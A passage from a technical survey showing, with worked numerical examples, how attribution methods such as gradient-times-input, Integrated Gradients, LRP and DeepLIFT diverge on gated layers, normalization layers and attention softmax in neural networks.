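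A sigmoid at the end of a network also causes problems for DeepLIFT. Shrikumar and colleagues consider sigmoid(x₁ + x₂) with a zero reference. If x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, x₁ scores 0.5, but if both are 100, each scores 0.25 because the output cannot rise further. They suggest explaining the sum before the sigmoid, where x₁ scores 100 in both cases.

SiLU and GELU are a milder case. Each multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1, so the ratio is simply the gate's value and cannot blow up. GI also counts the change in the gate. With s for the logistic sigmoid, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, derive

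z · SiLU′(z) = SiLU(z) + z² · s′(z)

The extra term is never negative. It is 0.20 at z = 1 and peaks at 0.44 near z = ±2.4. At z = −2.4 the output is −0.20, but GI gives +0.24, so even the sign of the contribution is wrong. LRP-ε, DeepLIFT and IG all give −0.20.

*Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) describes a more general Swish, z · s(βz), which is the line z/2 at β = 0 and approaches ReLU as β grows. Both extremes are homogeneous of degree 1, so GI and LRP-ε differ only on the curves between them. For the same reason, the two methods nearly agree for SiLU when z is large and positive.

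### Max pooling

Pooling in image networks replaces a group of neighbouring values with one. Average pooling is linear, so all six methods agree on it. Max pooling keeps the largest value. Multiplying every value by the same positive number multiplies the maximum by that number, so max pooling is homogeneous. But it is not linear, because max(3, 0) + max(0, 2) is 5, while max(3, 2) is 3.

| Method, for max(x₁, x₂) at (3, 2) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
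|---|---|---|---|
| GI, IG, LRP-ε | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At a max pooling layer, LRP-ε agrees with GI if it sends all the relevance to the largest input. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) therefore list max pooling among the parts that keep basic LRP equal to GI.

Occlusion gives x₁ only 1 because x₂ becomes the maximum when x₁ is removed. At (3, 2.9) its score for x₁ drops to 0.1, and at (3, 3) both inputs get zero even though the output is 3. GI has the opposite weakness, because its scores don't depend on the value of the smaller input, however close it is to the larger one.

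### Products

For f = x₁ · x₂ at (2, 3), the output is 6.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI, occlusion | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| IG, Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| LRP with equal splitting | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| LRP with everything passed to x₂ | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Setting either factor to zero removes the whole output, so 6 is the correct effect of removing each one. But the two scores cannot both be shares of the output, because they add up to 12, which is twice the output.

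LRP-ε divides relevance among the terms of a sum, so it needs an additional rule for products. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) compares two rules that conserve total relevance, one that splits it equally between the factors and one that gives it all to a single factor.

GI's doubling follows from Euler's identity. If g is homogeneous of degree a and h of degree b, then

g(αx) · h(αx) = αᵃ⁺ᵇ · g(x) · h(x)

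and the GI scores of the product sum to (a + b) times the output. Two factors of degree 1 give a factor of 2. Biases don't remove the doubling. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that if the full-gradient of each factor sums to that factor, the full-gradient of the product sums to twice the product. For (x₁ − 1) · x₂ at (3, 2), where the output is 4, GI gives 6 and 4 and the bias receives −2, for a total of 8.

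Degrees multiply when one layer feeds another, so a chain of n layers of degree 2 has degree 2ⁿ. Ten such layers would inflate the sum of the scores by a factor of 1,024. Real networks rarely have such a chain, because residual connections add each layer's input to its output, and the sum of a degree-1 and a degree-2 function is not homogeneous.

The doubling would leave the ranking of the features unchanged if every path from input to output had the same degree, but residual connections mix paths of different degrees, so it can change the ranking. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂ · x₃, where one word supplies x₁ = 5 and another supplies x₂ = x₃ = 2. The output is 9. GI gives the first word 5 and the second 4 + 4 = 8, while IG gives them 5 and 4. Removing the first word lowers the output by 5 and removing the second lowers it by 4, so GI ranks the two words in the wrong order.

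DeepLIFT can fail in the same way. Ancona and colleagues give the counterexample f = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) but no numbers. At (3, 2), both factors equal 2, so the output is 4, compared with 0 at the zero baseline.

1. The first ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 2, so its average slope is ⅔. The second ReLU's is 1.
2. The ordinary derivative of the product with respect to each factor is the other factor, 2.
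3. The score of x₁ is 3 · ⅔ · 2 = 4, and the score of x₂ is 2 · 1 · 2 = 4.

The scores sum to 8, twice the change they are supposed to explain. IG gives 2.67 and 1.33, which sum to 4. The failure doesn't depend on the bias of −1, since the same procedure gives (6, 6) for x₁ · x₂.

The fault is in step 2. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) defines DeepLIFT's multiplier as a contribution divided by a change from the reference, and a product's ordinary derivative does not fit this definition. Shrikumar and colleagues had already given a suitable multiplier for products in 2016, equal to the other factor's reference value plus half its change. Using it in the counterexample halves both derivatives and gives (2, 2), the Shapley values. The counterexample therefore applies to Ancona and colleagues' formulation of DeepLIFT, which replaces slopes only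 at activation functions.

### Gated feedforward layers

Between their attention layers, which contain products of their own, transformers have feedforward layers that process each token separately. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed building these layers from products. In its SwiGLU variant, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the same input, a gate value g and a second value u, and outputs SiLU(g) · u. The layer has no biases, so the total GI over the input features equals the total over g and u:

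[2 + g · (1 − s(g))] · SiLU(g) · u

The doubling is thus exact only at g = 0 and in the limit of large positive g. The multiplier peaks at 2.28 in between. For negative g it falls, reaching 1 near g = −1.3 and 0 near g = −2.2, and below that the total has the opposite sign to the output. With g = 1 and u = 2, the methods give the following scores:

| Method | g | u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI | 1.86 | 1.46 | 3.32 |
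| Occlusion | 1.46 | 1.46 | 2.92 |
| IG | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1.46 |
| Shapley value | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

IG and the Shapley value agree on a plain product but differ when the gate uses SiLU. SiLU curves upward near zero, which adds a g²u term, and IG gives two thirds of that term to g.

Replacing SiLU with ReLU makes the unit exactly homogeneous of degree 2, so GI gives exactly twice its output. A squared ReLU also has degree 2. Its slope is 2z and its output-to-input ratio is z, so GI doubles its output even without a second branch. *ParGLU* (2026) combines SwiGLU and squared-ReLU units in one layer and finds that the mixture predicts text better than either type alone. Removing the gates from such a layer would not necessarily remove the doubling, because squared-ReLU units also produce it.

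Gated layers are now standard in open-weight language models. BERT and GPT-2 used GELU without a second branch, but Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (updated April 2026) reports that SwiGLU has replaced it. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists the LLaMA and Qwen families among the models that use SwiGLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which has GELU in place of SwiGLU's SiLU.

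Moonshot's Kimi models have moved on from SwiGLU. Kimi K2.6 still used it in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card lists an activation called SiTU-GLU. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives its formula:

[4 · tanh(g/4) · s(g)] · [25 · tanh(u/25)]

For small g and u this is close to SwiGLU, and the GI scores again sum to about twice the output. For large values both tanh functions level off, so the output can't exceed 100 and the gradient shrinks towards zero. At g = 8 and u = 25 the GI scores sum to 0.70 of the output. GI can therefore overstate some units in a layer and understate others, so dividing all the scores by 2 would not correct it. Kimi's attention layers contain products too. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, replaced 24 of K3's gated attention layers with another gated type.

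### Gates in recurrent models

The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading language architecture before transformers, reads a sequence one step at a time and controls its memory with sigmoid gates. A typical product is tanh(z₁) · s(z₂), where the tanh carries the signal and the sigmoid s is the gate. If we treat the two activated values as features, GI gives each one the full product, so the scores sum to twice the product. If we treat z₁ and z₂ as the features instead, their scores shrink as the tanh and sigmoid level off at large inputs. When z₁ and z₂ are both 1, the product is 0.56 and the GI scores sum to 0.46. When both are 3, the product rises to 0.95 but the scores sum to 0.16.

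The number of factors grows with the length of the sequence, because the network multiplies its memory by a forget gate at every step. If we ignore the final tanh, the effect of the first word after 20 steps is a product of 22 factors: the signal, an input gate, 19 forget gates and an output gate. A backward rule that assigns the whole product to each factor would attribute 22 times that product in total.

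The sigmoid's unbounded ratio makes the problem worse for LRP-ε. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) cites evidence that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when the gates receive relevance, and treats the gates as fixed weights instead. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues defend the same choice, arguing that gates control the flow of information and are not information themselves. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT without a product rule also failed on an LSTM that classified film reviews, where it diverged from IG.

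Mamba, a more recent alternative to the transformer, has products in two places. It is a state-space model, which updates a running state hₜ at each token and reads the output from it:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜhₜ

In Mamba, the coefficients Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ depend on the input. The first token's output is C₁B₁x₁, which would have degree 3 if B₁ and C₁ were proportional to the input. Mamba then multiplies this output by a SiLU gate, which would raise the degree to about 4. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues derive a doubling at this gate, but it is exact only when the coefficients and SiLU's own gate are held constant.

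In 2024 they compared the sum of the GI scores with the output for a Mamba language model and a Mamba-based image classifier, and found large violations of conservation in both. They then corrected the backward pass in all three places and tested the effect of leaving out each correction in turn. The test deletes features in order of their scores, and a higher result means the scores better predict which deletions change the output.

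| Correction left out | Film reviews | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| SiLU | 1.94 | 4.62 |
| Final gate | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Input-dependent coefficients | 0.58 | 0.14 |

The SiLU correction hardly matters, which is consistent with its extra term being small. The final gate matters more, and the input-dependent coefficients matter far more than either, probably because their products accumulate over the whole sequence.

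## Normalization layers

Multiplying two parts of a network adds their degrees, and dividing one by the other subtracts them. LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide a vector of activations by a measure of its size. The numerator and denominator both have degree 1, apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, so the result has a degree close to 0 and its GI scores sum to nearly 0. BatchNorm, common in convolutional networks, has much milder effects because it divides by a constant stored during training.

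### BatchNorm and merging

During training, BatchNorm normalizes each channel of an image network with the mean and variance of the current batch. At inference it uses fixed running averages, μ and σ²:

BN(x) = γ(x − μ)/s + β, with s = √(σ² + ε)

Here γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero (not the ε in LRP-ε). As Mehri and colleagues point out, this map is affine because it multiplies x by γ/s and adds β − γμ/s. A ReLU network with BatchNorm therefore stays locally affine, and GI still equals LRP-ε with biases in the denominators. The added constant acts as a bias, so GI and IG can differ, as in any network with biases.

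Two affine maps in a row make one affine map, so a BatchNorm layer can disappear into its neighbour. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the formulas. A linear or convolutional layer with weights w and bias b, followed by BatchNorm, equals a single layer with

w′ = γw/s, b′ = γ(b − μ)/s + β

Merging BatchNorm into the preceding layer doesn't change the predictions or the GI and IG scores, but it changes the scores from some LRP rules. One is the z⁺ rule, which shares relevance only among positive contributions to a sum. Take a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 3), where it equals −1, followed by a BatchNorm that multiplies by −1. The output is 1. If the layers stay separate, BatchNorm passes its relevance of 1 to the unit, where only x₁ contributes positively, so x₁ receives all the relevance.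 The merged layer computes −2x₁ + x₂, so only x₂ contributes positively and receives all the relevance. LRP-ε gives (−2, 3) in both cases.

Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, used a rule of this kind to decide which filters to delete from image classifiers. They first merged every BatchNorm in their ResNets, because the scores would otherwise have depended on how they passed relevance through those layers. Zennit, an LRP toolkit described in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021), can do the merging automatically. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) mentions the alternative of replacing each BatchNorm with a 1×1 convolution, which keeps it as a separate step.

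Earlier work often bypassed BatchNorm, passing relevance through it unchanged. This leaves out how much the layer rescales each channel. If BatchNorm multiplies one channel by 10 and another by 0.1 before the next layer adds them, two equal activations contribute in the ratio 100 to 1, but bypassing gives them equal shares. Guillemot and colleagues compared bypassing with merging by eye. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, merging separated the object from the background more clearly, especially when the background was uneven. Merging made little difference on handwritten digits. For fully connected digit classifiers with BatchNorm, both methods highlighted the centre of the image whatever the digit, even though the classifiers were at least 97 per cent accurate.

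Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on ImageNet photographs in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. They blurred image regions in order of relevance and recorded how far the class score fell, so a higher number means the relevance scores found regions the classifier relied on. The first pair of columns uses LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and the z⁺ rule in the convolutions. The second pair uses the α2β1 rule, which doubles the weight of positive contributions and subtracts the negative ones.

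| Network | ε and z⁺, separate | ε and z⁺, merged | α2β1, separate | α2β1, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Merging helped most on DenseNet, where it is also hardest to do. DenseNet has a ReLU between each BatchNorm and the following convolution, so Pahde and colleagues first had to swap the BatchNorm and ReLU, moving the ReLU's threshold to compensate. Scores dropped on EfficientNet, so merging does not always improve them. Merging makes LRP give the same attributions for both forms of the network, but the quality of those attributions still depends on the LRP rule.

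### Dividing by the input's own size

LayerNorm works on one token at a time. It takes the mean and variance of that token's own activations and computes

yⱼ = (xⱼ − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

RMSNorm divides xⱼ by √(mean(x²) + ε) without subtracting the mean. Both LayerNorm and RMSNorm usually apply a learned scale afterwards, and LayerNorm usually adds a learned shift, but these steps are affine and raise no new problem. The denominator changes with every input, so it can't be folded into a fixed layer. Removing it requires changing the model, as researchers did when they fine-tuned GPT-2 without LayerNorm.

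*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests merging whole attention blocks by analogy with BatchNorm, but leaves the method to future work. The difficulty is older than transformers. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) extended LRP to a convolutional-network normalization layer that it classed as a product-type nonlinearity.

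How much relevance survives a LayerNorm follows from the same step that gave Euler's identity. Multiply x by α. Each centred activation x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − mean(x) becomes αx̃ⱼ, and the variance becomes α²Var, so

yⱼ(αx) = αx̃ⱼ / √(α²Var + ε)

Differentiating with respect to α at α = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ = yⱼ · [1 − Var/(ε + Var)] = yⱼ · ε/(ε + Var)

Now multiply both sides by ∂f/∂yⱼ and add up over j. If x affects the output only through this layer, the chain rule turns the left side into the GI total at the layer's input:

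Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = [ε/(ε + Var)] · Σⱼ yⱼ · ∂f/∂yⱼ

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives this result as Proposition 3.2 by treating centring and rescaling separately. Centring has degree 1 and conserves the total relevance, so all the loss comes from rescaling. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance remains. Ali and colleagues observed this "relevance collapse" when they plotted GI relevance on either side of a LayerNorm. Only an ε much larger than the variance would prevent the collapse, but the layer would then no longer normalize its input.

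Ali and colleagues describe the mean and variance as computed over a channel, while a standard transformer computes them over the activations of one token. The algebra is the same for any group of values that share a mean and variance, but the total that vanishes is the total over that group. In a standard transformer, each token's total therefore vanishes separately.

Mehri and colleagues prove a related result for division in general. If the full-gradient of a numerator sums to the numerator, and that of a denominator sums to the denominator, the full-gradient of the quotient sums to exactly zero. LayerNorm's denominator doesn't meet this condition because of ε, so they prove separately that the sum for LayerNorm tends to zero as ε does.

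There is also a geometric explanation. *ReZero is All You Need* (2020) notes that shifting the mean or rescaling the variance of LayerNorm's input doesn't change its output. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to both the vector of ones and the centred input x̃. The input x is a combination of these two vectors, so its dot product with the gradient, which is the sum of the token's GI scores, is zero. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the full gradient, which consists of a factor inversely proportional to the length of the centred input and projections that remove these two directions. LayerNorm doesn't remove the gradient in other directions, so individual activations can still have large GI scores even though the scores sum to zero over the token.

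### RMSNorm on two activations

RMSNorm shows the effect better than LayerNorm in a two-number example, because LayerNorm's outputs for two unequal numbers are always 1 and −1 when ε is negligible. For the input (3, 4), the mean square is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5 and its root is 3.536, so RMSNorm's outputs are 0.849 and 1.131. The table gives attributions for the first output, 0.849.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
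|---|---|---|---|
| GI | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.849 | −0.566 | 0.283 |
| Shapley value | 1.131 | −0.283 | 0.849 |
| GI with a constant denominator | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| IG from zero, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 4.49 | −3.65 | 0.85 |

GI starts with the direct effect of x₁, which is the full 0.849, and subtracts each activation's effect on the denominator. Since x₁ supplies 9/25 of the sum of squares, GI subtracts 9/25 of 0.849, or 0.305, from x₁'s attribution. It subtracts the other 16/25, or 0.543, from x₂'s attribution. The two deductions add up to exactly the output, so the attributions sum to zero.

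The negative score of x₂ reflects its real effect on the first output. Setting x₂ to zero shrinks the denominator and raises that output from 0.849 to 1.414, so occlusion gives x₂ a score of −0.566. Holding the denominator constant conserves the total, but it ignores this effect and gives x₂ a score of zero.

In a real token vector, GI's score for any single activation is close to its occlusion score. Suppose a token has 1,000 activations, all equal to 1, so that each RMSNorm output is also 1. Removing any activation other than the first raises the first output by only 0.0005. For that output, GI gives each of those 999 activations a score of −0.001 and the first activation a score of 0.999. These sum to zero because the 999 negative scores cancel the positive one. This is a problem when someone adds the activations' scores to get one score per word, a common way to explain language models.

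### Integrated Gradients near zero

IG only partly repairs the collapse for RMSNorm. Because IG satisfies conservation, its scores have the correct sum, but the individual scores become large and depend on ε.

At a point αx on the path from zero to x, the gradient of a degree-0 function is 1/α times the gradient at x, and the integral of 1/α from 0 to 1 is infinite. In the example, the second half of the path adds 0.376 to the score of x₁ and subtracts 0.376 from that of x₂. The segment from a quarter to a half of the way along the path has the same effect, as does each further halving toward zero. The scores stay finite only because ε dominates the denominator within about a thousandth of the path's length from zero.

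The score of x₂ shows the dependence exactly:

IG₂ = −∫₀¹ 24α² / (12.5α² + ε)^(3/2) dα = −0.543 · [arsinh(u) − u/√(1 + u²)], with u = √(12.5/ε)

When ε is small, the bracket is close to ½ ln(50/ε) − 1. At ε = 10⁻⁵ it equals 6.71, so x₂ gets −3.65 and x₁ gets 0.849 + 3.65 = 4.49. Each time ε shrinks tenfold, both scores grow by 0.63 in magnitude. At 10⁻¹², the value BERT uses, x₁ gets 8.87 and x₂ gets −8.02. The prediction hardly changes, so two models that behave almost identically can receive quite different scores because they use different values of ε.

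A second problem is that an approximation with too few steps misses most of the output, because in this example more than 99 per cent of the output appears in the first one per cent of the path. Each gradient in the table is taken at the midpoint of its step.

| Gradients averaged | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.19 | −3.18 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 4.16 | −3.80 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 4.48 | −3.66 | 0.83 |
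| Exact integral | 4.49 | −3.65 | 0.85 |

Mehri and colleagues used 50 steps in their experiments with vision transformers. With 50 steps, the sum in this example collapses almost as much as it does for GI, and for any fixed number of steps it tends to zero as ε shrinks. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the scores approximately add up to the change in output. The first two rows of the table would fail this check, but the third would pass even though its scores still depend on ε, so a correct sum doesn't show that the baseline was good.

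A baseline away from zero avoids the problem if the path to the input also stays away from zero. From the baseline (1, 1), where the first output is 1, IG gives (0.58, −0.73), and making ε smaller has no noticeable effect. However, these scores explain a different change, the fall in the output from 1 to 0.849. For vectors with many activations, the path will usually stay well away from zero. For example, if the baseline and input are perpendicular and have equal length, the line between them never comes closer to zero than 71 per cent of that length. With LayerNorm, the path must also avoid points where all the activations are equal, because the variance is zero there.

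Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the all-zero embedding as a baseline for text in 2017. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) compared it with the embedding of a mask token, using 100 and 1,000 steps, and *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) also considered padding and mean embeddings. The effect of a zero embedding depends on the vector that reaches the norm, which users seldom check. If a model adds position embeddings before its first norm and only the word embeddings are set to zero, that vector is not zero, so the baseline can be less harmful than the example suggests.

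*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) integrates through a language model's final norm, starting from the mean hidden vector of the sequence. With few steps, the usual sum of gradients missed the correct total by an amount roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps. Nguyen removes this error by summing observed changes in the output instead of gradients. This works because IG-Lens gives each layer a single score, which requires only the outputs at the two ends of each segment. Dividing that score among the activations would still require gradients.

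### Where the norm sits

Proposition 3.2 assumes that the input affects the output only through the norm. Whether that holds depends on the network's wiring.

BERT adds a word, a position and a segment embedding for each token and applies LayerNorm directly to the sum. Each token's GI total just before this norm is therefore practically zero, however important the word is and whatever the later layers do. The word embedding's own score can be nonzero, but it must almost exactly cancel the combined score of the position and segment embeddings. A word can then get a large positive score just because its position got a large negative one.

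Many later language models instead place the norms inside branches, with residual connections around them. A simple case is f = x₁ + N₁(x), where N₁ is the first output of RMSNorm. At (3, 4), f is 3.849. Doubling the input gives 6.849, which is neither the same nor twice as much, so f has no single degree. GI gives (3.543, −0.543), which sums to 3. This total includes the residual connection's full value but none of the branch's 0.849.

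These models usually apply one more norm before the output, which can reverse the sign of the total. Suppose a token vector x = (1, 4) passes along the residual connection and a normalized branch adds (2, 0). The final norm then receives (3, 4), and its first output is again 0.849. The GI total at (3, 4) is zero and the branch's share is 2 × 0.181 = 0.362, so the token vector's share is −0.362. The total at the network's input is also −0.362, although the output is positive, because rescaling x doesn't change what the branch adds.

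A trained network comes closer to degree 0 when its branches are large compared with the residual connection. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) trained two layers of normalized attention without residual connections on a topology task with three-dimensional data, and the model easily learned to ignore the scale of its input. In a full transformer, the residual connections broke this invariance, but training partly restored it by making the attention outputs longer than the vectors they were added to. Peri-LN puts norms at both ends of each branch. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that this bounds the size of what enters the branch. The residual connection still bypasses both norms, so the function as a whole again has no single degree.

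Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the GI scores with the output in two trained transformers, one that classified film reviews and one that recognized handwritten digits. The sum matched the output poorly in both. For the digits, the two were almost anticorrelated, so examples with higher outputs tended to have lower sums. The example with the final norm shows that normalization alone can produce a negative sum for a positive output. Attention also breaks conservation, though, so normalization may not fully explain these results.

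## Attention and softmax

Normalization removes almost all of the GI total. An attention head can make the total too large or too small, or give it the opposite sign from the output, because the head multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and passes some of them through a softmax.

### How a head computes its output

Attention lets each token of a text draw on the others. A head uses three learned matrices to turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. For one token, it then proceeds as follows:

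1. It multiplies this token's query with the key of every token i and divides by the square root of the key's dimension. This gives the score sᵢ.
2. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one: pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).
3. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

An attention head would be linear if its attention weights were constants. It is nonlinear because it multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, and because it applies a softmax. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that GI attributions for the product of query and key sum to twice that product, as they do for the products in gated feedforward layers. Without the softmax, the head would multiply a query, a key and a value, and the attributions would sum to three times its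 output. The softmax is not homogeneous of any degree, so with it the excess over the output depends on the input.

### Twice a covariance

Ali and colleagues calculate this excess in their Proposition 3.1. They treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer, so the head averages the token vectors themselves, y = Σ pᵢxᵢ. The query comes from a token x′, which may belong to the same text. The derivation has four steps:

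1. Raising one score increases that token's weight and lowers the others, so ∂y/∂sᵢ = pᵢ(xᵢ − y).
2. With the weights held fixed, the tokens contribute Σ pᵢxᵢ = y, which is exactly the output.
3. Each token also acts through its own score. The score is linear in xᵢ, so multiplying its derivative by xᵢ gives back sᵢ. Over all tokens this adds Σ pᵢsᵢ(xᵢ − y), which is the covariance of scores and token vectors when token i has probability pᵢ.
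4. The scores are linear in the query token too, so x′ adds the same covariance again.

Multiplying by the gradient of the network's output f and summing over all query positions j gives

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(s, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

where R is the GI total of a token vector. Conservation fails whenever the last term is not zero. It usually isn't, since the scores are computed from the same vectors that the head averages.

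The proposition assumes that the scores and the token vectors both average to zero under every set of attention weights. Ali and colleagues say that this mainly serves to simplify the equation, and their appendix gives a general form in which the two covariances appear as

E[(s − E[s]) · x] + E[s · (x − E[x])]

Both terms expand to E[sx] − E[s]E[x], the ordinary covariance, so the simple equation holds without the assumption. Linear scores do matter, because a bias in the query matrix changes the query's term. A bias in the key matrix adds the same amount to every score and cancels.

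When the scores are small, the output is close to the plain average of the tokens plus the covariance of scores and tokens. That covariance is a product of a query, a key and a value, so GI counts it three times instead of once, and the two extra counts are where the 2 comes from.

### Two tokens and one query

Take a head with two tokens that are single numbers, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, and a query q = 1. The scores q · x are 0 and 2, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the output is 1.76. The token x₁ is already at the zero baseline, so every method gives it zero. The other scores are:

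| Method | q | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI | 0.42 | 2.18 | 2.60 |
| IG | 0.23 | 1.53 | 1.76 |
| Shapley value | 0.38 | 1.38 | 1.76 |
| Occlusion | 0.76 | 1.76 | 2.52 |

The covariance of scores and tokens is 0.42, so the proposition predicts a GI total of 1.76 + 0.84 = 2.60, which matches the table. The match holds even though neither the scores nor the tokens average to zero, which confirms that the centering assumption is unnecessary.

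The other three methods differ in how they divide the interaction between q and x₂. With q set to zero, both tokens get a weight of ½ and the output is 1. With x₂ set to zero, the output is 0. So x₂ alone contributes 1, q alone contributes nothing, and their interaction adds 0.76. Occlusion gives the full 0.76 to each of them, while the Shapley value splits it equally. IG gives q less than a third of it, because x₂ affects the output both as a value and through its score. The lowest-order part of the interaction is qx₂²/4, and IG gives two thirds of that part to x₂.

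GI can also give scores the wrong sign. With q = −1, the head attends mostly to x₁ and the output falls to 0.24. The covariance is now −0.42, so the GI scores must sum to 0.24 − 0.84 = −0.60. GI gives q a score of −0.42, which is reasonable because this query lowers the output from 1 to 0.24. But it also gives x₂ a score of −0.18, although x₂ supplies the entire output and IG gives it +0.47. Attention can therefore produce a negative total for a positive output even without a normalization layer.

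### A zeroed token still takes weight

Although x₁ is zero, it receives 12 per cent of the attention, which lowers the output to 1.76. Deleting the token from the sequence would raise it to 2. None of the methods in the table reflects this effect, because they all compare x₁ with zero, which is already its value.

Setting a token to zero can increase its attention weight. If its score was −3, the score rises to 0 and its weight relative to every other token grows by a factor of e³, or about 20. Occlusion then measures the combined effect of removing the token's value and shifting attention from the other tokens to the zeroed one.

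In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) draw a stronger conclusion from the fact that attention weights sum to one. An additive model gives each token a number and outputs the sum of these numbers plus a constant. If a text consists of one word repeated, an additive model's output changes by the same amount with every repetition. However, an attention head that averages identical values returns the same vector however many there are. They therefore conclude (Proposition 4.1) that a single-layer transformer cannot represent an additive model on texts of varying length, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output. They also give an example from BERT, trained on film reviews, where the output for two joined passages was not the sum of the outputs for the separate passages.

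The proof leaves out position embeddings and depends on comparing texts of different lengths. At a fixed length, an attention head whose scores are all zero computes a plain average, which is additive. So the result is more relevant to methods that delete tokens than to those that replace them with zeros.

### From uniform attention to the actual pattern

If every vector entering a head is multiplied by α, the queries, keys and values scale by α, and the scores scale by α². At α = 0 all the scores are zero, so the head spreads its attention evenly. An IG path from a zero baseline therefore starts at uniform attention and gradually reaches the pattern the model uses on the real input.

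In the example, the weight on x₂ is 0.50 at α = 0, 0.62 at α = 0.5 and 0.88 at α = 1. At α = 2 the output is 4.00, whereas a function homogeneous of degree 1 would give 3.52. For very small α the head takes a plain average, and for very large α it selects the token with the highest score, as max pooling does. Both operations are homogeneous of degree 1, so the GI excess arises at intermediate α.

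A normalization layer just before the head cancels most of the scaling. If all the tokens shrink together, the attention pattern stays nearly constant along most of the path and becomes uniform only close to zero, where ε dominates the denominator of the norm. IG then averages over fewer unrealistic attention patterns, but it is also subject to the problems that normalization causes near zero.

When all scores are zero, softmax still gives each of n tokens a weight of 1/n, which works like a bias because no query or key has affected it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) interprets softmax's nonzero output for zero inputs this way. In the example, this default share is 0.50 of the 0.88 weight on x₂. A backward method that divides the weight's relevance among the scores has to leave the default share unassigned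 or credit it to scores that didn't produce it.

You et al. describe the resulting error as a structural bias. If all the features are close to zero, the weights are uniform and LRP spreads relevance evenly over the tokens, although removing any of them would change almost nothing. Existing propagation rules also differ on whether to pass relevance through the softmax at all.

### When the gradient to the scores vanishes

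If the query in the example rises from 1 to 5, the scores become 0 and 10. Almost all the attention goes to x₂, and the output is 2.00.

| Method | q | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI | 0.001 | 2.001 | 2.002 |
| IG | 0.17 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Without the query the output would be 1, so the query accounts for half of the actual output. GI attributes almost nothing to the query because the attention is saturated: a small change in the scores no longer shifts any attention weight. GI's attributions still add up to nearly the correct total, so checking conservation would not reveal the error.

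When a saturated function has only one feature, as in Sarpong and Commey's example 1 − e^(−5x), IG attributes the whole change in output to that feature. In the attention head, IG's attributions also sum to the change in output, but the query's share falls from 0.23 to 0.17 as attention becomes more concentrated, and to 0.08 at q = 20. The stronger the query, the earlier on the path attention concentrates on x₂. At that point x₂ is still small, so moving weight to it changes the output little.

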